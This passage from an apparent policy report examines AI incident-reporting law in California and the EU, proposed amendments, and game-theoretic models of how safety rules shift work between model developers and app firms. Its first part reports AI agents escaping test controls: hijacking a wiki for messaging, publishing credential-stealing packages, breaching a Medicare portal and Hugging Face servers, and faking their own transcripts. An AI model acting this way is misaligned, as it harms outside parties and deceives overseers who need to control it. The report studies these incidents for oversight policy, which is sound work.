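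The case for a duty to report also became stronger after the hearing. In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, and LawAI later noted that some agents had successfully faked their own transcripts, which looks much more like deceiving the developer. The remaining obstacle is that a reportable incident must materially increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, but a company could still argue that stealing the answers to a test doesn't materially increase the risk of killing 50 people.

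The state would learn little even from a reportable incident. The developer has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The law doesn't authorise Cal OES to demand an investigation or a follow-up.

SB 53 has one duty written specifically for internal use. Large frontier developers must regularly send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. LawAI points out that a company can limit what the state learns by assessing less.

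### What OpenAI reported

The Hugging Face incident was not the only one in which OpenAI's agents interfered with other people's computers during 2026.

| Incident | What the agents did | Report to the EU's AI Office | Who else learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki, spring | Took over a dormant website to exchange messages | Yes, but the Commission won't say when | The public, after the fact |
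| RubyGems, May | Flooded a public library of software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials | No | The public, after the Hugging Face incident |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | Breached a government health data portal | OpenAI has not said | The Australian government, in September |
| Hugging Face, July | Broke into the company's servers | Yes | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |

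LawAI doesn't give a date for the Hugging Face report to the AI Office. KQED reports that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about that incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that such reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

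The RubyGems packages that tried to steal credentials were a cyberattack on people outside the company, so they come close to what the Commission describes in its guidelines. Whether OpenAI had to report them depends on how serious the attack was and whether a model on the EU market took part. The same questions apply to the Medicare breach. The definition of a serious incident doesn't explicitly require the harm to occur in the EU, so the portal's location in Australia doesn't necessarily exempt the breach. In California, neither incident would have been reportable without an injury or a finding of deception.

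Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The three-month delay exposes a gap in Article 55 and SB 53 that a better definition wouldn't close. Both require reports to regulators, but neither requires a developer to tell the organisation its agents broke into. That organisation needs to know most urgently, because it has to change its passwords and find out what the agents took.

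### Proposals to amend the reporting duties

California has moved fastest to change its law. On 18 September CalMatters reported that Governor Newsom had ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). These would include a way to shut down dangerous models, an idea from the bill he vetoed in 2024. Executive Order N-9-26 also called for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a loss of control like the one at OpenAI. LawAI responded by proposing detailed amendments to SB 53.

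| | SB 53 now | LawAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic damage | Theft of unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of controls, or an autonomous cyberattack, even if no harm results |
| Near misses | Not covered | Reportable, along with anything the developer considers important for public safety |
| Which models | Above 10^26 operations | Any general-purpose model of a frontier developer, including those in training |
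| New categories | Need a new law | Cal OES can add them by regulation |
| Investigation | No special powers | Cal OES can demand records and testimony, examine systems and publish findings |
| Internal use | Summaries of whatever the developer assesses | Quarterly reports on set risks, and an update within 24 hours if a risk rises substantially |
| Sharing | Some government bodies | Also other states, and confidential alerts to developers with the same weakness |

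The most important change is to require a report when something observable happens, such as a model getting past its developer's controls. An OpenAI team noticed agents with forbidden internet access around 26 May 2026. Under this rule and the existing 15-day deadline, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If the 15 days had started only with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

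A report in June would not have stopped the tests by itself, but it would have required someone at OpenAI to find out what had happened and sign a description of it. The leaders who didn't know about the message board would probably have heard of it. LawAI also wants developers to have reasonable procedures to detect incidents, so that a company can't escape the duty to report by failing to look.

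California's recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, independent testing during training as well as after release, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California (2026), in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Four legislators have drafted bills based on the report, and Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for them (Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting" and will probably be the one to decide whether to call a special session, which would let the new laws take effect at once.

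For the EU, LawAI recommends that the AI Office amend its guidelines to confirm that attacks by a model and near misses that reveal a materially higher risk count as reportable incidents. LawAI also recommends extending reporting to purely internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU. The AI Office can clarify its guidelines fairly quickly, but LawAI is unsure whether the current Act could support the extension.

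### Objections to wider reporting

Developers can fairly object that nobody knows which incidents they should have to report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022 and that the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable incident. LawAI proposes listing observable events, which is better than asking a company to judge catastrophic risk. But "circumvention of its developer's controls" is still very broad. Agents exploit loopholes constantly, and a developer that runs millions of tests could have to send the state thousands of reports about minor incidents, such as an agent opening the wrong file. The periodic, aggregated reports that Arnold and Llerena suggest would suit these cases, and developers could file individual reports only for incidents that affect someone else's systems or the security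 of the weights.

Safety tests are supposed to provoke bad behaviour, so a duty to report it might penalise the companies that test most carefully. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would partly address this by requiring reports of certain events only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for it, yet that incident began in a structured test and might be exempt. A better exemption would apply only until an agent gets out of the test environment.

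Developers may also fear that reporting will distract engineers during an emergency, reveal trade secrets or lead to punishment. Well-designed reporting rules can mostly address these concerns. Arnold and Llerena would accept a brief initial notice, with a full report once the company has the incident under control. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, and a report under the EU's code is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further and protecting companies from sanctions for what they report, as aviation regulators do. That would encourage honesty, but the protection shouldn't extend to a developer that ignored repeated warnings before the incident.

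The remaining objection is that companies already disclose serious incidents voluntarily. OpenAI published a long technical report and let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its models' behaviour. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But the RubyGems and Medicare cases show that voluntary disclosure can be uneven even within one company, and Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI no longer relies on this objection. It has asked California to strengthen SB 53 and told Reuters that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS.

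## How a duty on one company changes what others do

A duty to report incidents falls on the developer, but many AI products involve at least two companies. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The developer trains the model, runs general tests and adds safeguards. The medical software firm checks the model in clinical use, arranges human review and monitors errors. Each company can do a little less on safety if it expects the other to do more, so a rule for one may change how much the other does.

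Laufer compares this to a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they know every restaurant will do a final inspection.

Policymakers often start by asking which company is best placed to prevent a harm. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend identifying that company as precisely as possible. Laufer thinks policymakers should instead ask what each company needs to contribute and how a rule for one will affect the rest.

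### A game between a developer and a specialist

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this concern as a mathematical game between a regulator, a developer that builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist company that adapts it to a field such as medicine. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer's model, the finished product or both. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue. The developer builds the model to some level of performance and safety, and the specialist can improve either further before selling the product. If either company pulls out, both earn nothing.

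The revenue grows steadily with performance and safety, but the cost of improving them grows with the square of the improvement. Adding two units of safety costs four times as much as adding one. In some versions of the game, working on safety also makes performance cheaper or more expensive to improve.

Laufer and colleagues solve the game by working backwards. They calculate the specialist's best response to each model the developer might build, then find the model that earns the developer the most given those responses.

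Their simplest version leaves out performance. Let x be the safety of the developer's model and y the safety of the finished product. The product earns r for each unit of y, and the developer gets a share d of this revenue. The constants a and b set the cost of safety for the two companies.

Developer's profit = d × r × y − a × x²

Specialist's profit = (1 − d) × r × y − b × (y − x)²

Without regulation, the specialist adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens at (1 − d)r/2b, however safe the model already was. Each unit of safety in the model therefore makes the finished product one unit safer and brings in revenue, so the developer invests too, up to dr/2a.

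### How a weak floor lowers safety

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to have a safety level of at least f. If the developer does little, the specialist has to bring the product up to f and has no reason to go further. A slightly safer model would save the specialist some work but leave the product at f, so the developer would pay for the improvement and earn nothing from it. If the developer chooses to rely on the floor, it therefore builds the least safe model with which the specialist can still break even:

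x = f − √((1 − d) × r × f / b), or zero if this is negative.

If the floor f is only slightly below the product's unregulated safety, the developer loses very little revenue by relying on the floor and saves a substantial part of its costs. It therefore cuts its investment, the specialist raises safety only to the floor, and the product ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor has this effect for any revenue split that gives both companies a share.

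For example, let r, a and b all equal 1, and let the companies share revenue equally. Without a rule, each contributes 0.25, for a final safety of 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. The regulator then sets a floor of 0.49 for the finished product. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist has to add the whole 0.49. This costs it 0.49², or 0.2401, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The developer receives the same revenue but spends nothing, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

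A lower floor can reduce safety more. With a floor of 0.40, the developer still gains by investing nothing, and the product's safety falls by a fifth. If the floor is below 0.375, investing nothing would lose the developer more revenue than it saves, so the floor has no effect.

The table applies the paper's equations to several rules, with the revenue split fixed at one half.

| Floor for the model | Floor for the product | Developer contributes | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
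|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The problem remains even if the companies can renegotiate. In the paper's calculation for the floor of 0.49, the companies learn of the rule and then choose the revenue split that maximises their combined profit. The developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue, and final safety is again 0.49.

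### When a floor works

A safety floor at or above the unregulated level of 0.5 can't make the product less safe, because the specialist has to reach it. A floor of 1 on the specialist alone doubles final safety, but it leaves the specialist with no profit and more than doubles the developer's. A small firm with no profit might quit after one bad month. If the floor is above 2, the companies can't both cover their costs, so they abandon the product.

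Floors of 0.5 for the model and 1 for the product achieve the same safety and leave both companies better off than they were without regulation. The companies wouldn't meet these levels voluntarily because the specialist would gain by breaking its promise. Once the developer had contributed 0.5, the specialist could add 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5 and make 0.31 instead of 0.25. The developer would then make only 0.13, so it wouldn't contribute 0.5 in the first place. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts in its own interest and both end up worse off. The law helps both companies by making the promise enforceable.

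The developer's floor has to be high enough to keep the rule from backfiring. If the regulator combined the floor of 0.49 with a floor of only 0.1 for the model, the developer would cut its contribution to 0.1 and the rule would still backfire. A floor of 0.25, the developer's unregulated contribution, would bring final safety back to 0.5.

### One developer and three specialists

The paper also describes a game with one developer and three specialists, in which both performance and safety matter. When the regulator sets a safety floor of 1.2 for all three finished products, two of them become less safe, and the combined safety of the three falls. Regulating only the developer makes all three slightly safer. Combining a floor of 0.8 for the developer with the 1.2 floor for the specialists keeps those improvements and makes the least safe product safer still.

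A regulator is likely to run into this problem if it sets one minimum standard for every industry. That standard may be demanding for a shopping assistant but lower than what hospitals already expect. If the developer responds by doing less work on the model that both products use, the hospital's product can get worse even though the rule was not meant to affect it.

The number of failures depends on the example. In a June 2025 revision by Laufer and colleagues, the corresponding figure shows the rule backfiring for all three specialists. The journal version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, warns that such figures are illustrations and "not calibrated measurements of contemporary regulation". The figures show that backfiring is possible, but a legislator can't use them to estimate how likely it is.

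The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study on 20 July 2026 (Yildirim, 2026). Yildirim's headline, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, goes further than the study, which finds that weak rules can be worse than none if they fall mainly on the specialist. In the study's game, a floor on the developer alone never backfires.

### What the result depends on

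The game assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. This is plausible for crisis detection but much less plausible for a model's tendency to deceive users or cheat at tasks, which an app firm may be unable to fix or even notice. If the specialist can't fill the gap, it can't sell a legal product, so the developer has to keep investing to have a customer.

For a law to backfire in this way, the market must also already reward some safety. If the companies would otherwise invest only in performance, safety without regulation is zero and no rule can lower it, so a law against something that companies currently ignore can't have this effect.

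The developer's share also matters. In the numerical example, when the share is 20% instead of 50%, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) uses a similar game in which a developer gives up more of its revenue the more open it makes its model. Together, these results suggest that backfiring is a smaller concern for open weights, because their developer has less revenue from other firms' products to protect and already invests less to protect it.

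A newer economic model contradicts this result. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one developer that supplies an AI model to several firms competing for customers, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The developer invests in safety and then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms also do safety work of their own. In this model, a safety floor below the level the firms would reach anyway changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces the developer's investment.

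Tsoy attributes the difference to the simplified costs in Laufer and colleagues' game and to its lack of detailed bargaining and competition. The timing of the bargain probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies settle the split before anyone invests, so the developer gets no extra payment for reducing the specialist's work. In Tsoy's model, the companies settle the fee after the developer invests, and the developer gets a higher fee for a safer AI model because it saves the firms money.

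Real API sales look more like Tsoy's model in this respect, since a firm can usually test a finished model before committing to it. But most developers sell at list prices, which a small start-up can't negotiate. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, treats the firms as alike, and assumes regulators enforce the rules perfectly. Very strict rules can still drive the developer out of the market or lead firms to stop using AI.

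Both models also have only one developer, which may be their least realistic feature. App firms can choose between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many open AI models, which behave very differently. A firm that must meet a legal minimum has a good reason to pick the model that needs the least extra work. A rule aimed only at app firms could therefore lead developers to compete on safety, rather than backfire. This effect would be weaker if switching models were expensive, or if app firms couldn't tell which model was safer.

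Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies. Researchers could do so by measuring how often the leading API models flatter users before and after 1 January 2027, when New York's limits on flattery take effect. The limits bind operators, not developers as such. If developers leave the work of reducing flattery to app firms, models from companies without a consumer chatbot of their own should get worse, or at least improve more slowly.

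Connecticut's chatbot law relies on industry standards, so it looks the most like a weak floor on the specialist. But Connecticut has about 1% of the US population, so few developers would change a model because of its law. In the EU, developers of the largest models have duties of their own, which makes backfiring less likely. Developers of models below the compute threshold have far fewer duties, and a chatbot built on one of those models is closer to the case that worries Laufer and colleagues.

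### What a developer must tell the firms downstream

In the game, the specialist knows exactly how safe the model is before starting work, but a real app firm depends on what the developer tells it and on its own tests. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that want to build systems on them. The documentation must give these firms a good understanding of what the model can and can't do and help them meet their own legal duties.

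Annex XII of the EU AI Act lists the minimum information that a model's developer must give downstream firms. It includes the tasks the model is meant for, the developer's acceptable use policy, the model's size and architecture, the kinds and maximum length of input, the tools needed to build the model into a product, and where the training data came from. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to answer downstream firms' requests for further information, normally within 14 days, if it is necessary to understand the model.

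From this list, the start-up with the role-play app would learn how much text the model can process, but not necessarily how often the model flatters teenagers or claims to be human. The Act doesn't explicitly require the developer to share its test results with downstream firms, although the AI Office gets full reports on the most capable models. The start-up could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without those results. A clearer rule would require developers to pass on the results that are relevant to a downstream firm's duties, such as how often the model discloses that it is an AI while playing a persona, or how it responds to a user in crisis after 200 messages. The exemption for open-source models covers this documentation duty, but anyone can test those models.

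*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that providers disclose whom they supply with models, or at least enough for outside researchers to study the effects. Firms that use the models would evaluate them in context and disclose information about their own users. The paper focuses on fairness, where the same model can be harmless in one setting and discriminatory in another. A speech recognition model that makes more mistakes with some dialects is a nuisance when it takes notes, but it can affect a verdict when it transcribes a trial.

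The same arrangement would help with safety. If a hundred app firms each see the model fail once, they may all miss the pattern, but a developer that received all the reports would notice it. With a list of the developer's customers, a regulator would also know which apps to check first when someone finds a fault in the model. App firms may not want to reveal their failures to a supplier that also competes with them, so a regulator or an independent body might have to collect the reports.

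### Contracts as private regulation

Developers already regulate app firms through contracts. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy required businesses with customer-facing chatbots to tell users that they were talking to an AI, and required firms that offered products to minors to add further safeguards. Such terms impose interface-level duties even in countries that have no disclosure law, and a developer can enforce them by cutting off access, which is faster than going to court.

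However, a developer rarely sees the finished app. It can monitor the requests that reach its model, but it can't tell from them whether a customer's website is missing a label. It also earns money from each customer, which gives it a reason not to cut them off. Contract terms are therefore most useful against firms whose misuse is visible in the API traffic or becomes a public scandal.

The terms also mostly place duties on the customer. In the numerical game, the developer does best when the specialist has a high floor and the developer has none. A large developer can get a similar result through its standard terms, which can make the customer responsible for testing the product and complying with the law. A bank that spends millions on AI may be able to negotiate a promise about the model in return, while the start-up accepts the standard terms without negotiating.

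Commercial software contracts commonly cap what a supplier owes. Suppose a start-up pays an AI developer $60,000 a year for the use of its model, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If a fault in the model leads to a $1 million judgment against the start-up, the start-up can recover at most 6% of it from the developer. A lawmaker who wants the developer to prevent such faults can't assume that the contract will pass their cost back to the developer.

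### When a rule for one service changes a shared model

A duty on a service can lead the developer to change the model that many other services use. New York's flattery rule may have this effect. The developer could train a separate version for minors in New York, but that version would need its own tests and updates, so retraining the main model may be cheaper.

When OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had improved ChatGPT's responses to people in crisis, it also added emotional reliance on AI and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for its future models. A harm that appeared in one product thus changed the testing of models that OpenAI also sells through its API.

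The developer in Laufer and colleagues' game sells nothing directly to the public. A developer with its own chat app has to meet the chatbot rules itself, so it gains much less by leaving the work to others. Its customers also benefit when it does the work. If 1,000 app firms each needed a $20,000 filter against flattery, they would spend $20 million. A developer could save them most of that by retraining its model for $2 million. Tsoy finds that a developer may still invest too little, because it receives only part of what its work is worth to its customers. The firms would gain by paying the developer jointly, but bargaining with it one at a time doesn't achieve that.

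Some customers may dislike a model trained hard against flattery. A tool for novelists, for example, might need to write a fawning courtier, which such a model could do badly. App firms can often keep using an older version for a while, but they have to switch when the developer retires it.

A duty on a model developer can also affect companies that build services on its models. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fast Company Middle East reports. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A firm that had built an app on one of them would have had to switch models or wait, even if all its users were American.

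Filters have a milder version of this effect. If a developer blocks some biology questions across its API to reduce the risk of biological weapons, a start-up's app for revising virology will refuse some of its students' questions. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it warned API customers that they could lose access if their users repeatedly sent high-risk biology requests. A start-up that wants to keep its access has to watch its users more closely, although no law about its interface requires it to.

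### Who pays when something goes wrong

So far, courts have found it easiest to hold the company that deals with the customer responsible. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, and the tribunal didn't consider whether the airline could recover it from whoever supplied the software.

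Some US judges have allowed claims against companies further up the supply chain. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to sue Workday, which supplies hiring software, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that rejected him. In May 2025 the Florida judge in the Character.AI case let claims proceed against Google as well as the app's developer. The mother of a boy who had died by suicide alleged that Google had supplied a component of the product and helped build it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't establish how far a model supplier is liable.

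The EU's new Product Liability Directive should make such claims easier. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. If a defective component makes a product defective, an injured person can claim against both the component's manufacturer and the product's manufacturer, and can recover the full amount from either. A contract between the two companies can't remove that right and can affect only how they split the compensation between themselves afterwards.

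Suppose a medical app built on another company's model causes a patient €1 million of harm, and the app firm has only €200,000. Under the directive, the patient could recover the remaining €800,000 from the model's developer if the model was defective. If the fault lay only in the app firm's instructions, the developer would owe nothing, so each company would have a strong reason to blame the other. The logs and test results each had kept would then be important evidence of where the fault lay.

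In an extension of the model, Tsoy makes the developer liable for accidents and finds similar results to when only the app firms pay. This is plausible if the companies can adjust their fees to reflect who bears the risk. It is less convincing when an app firm can't afford the damages, because a firm that would go bankrupt from a much smaller loss has little reason to spend more on preventing a very large one. Developer liability matters most in that case, since it gives a company that can pay a reason to build a safer model and to be careful about whom it supplies.
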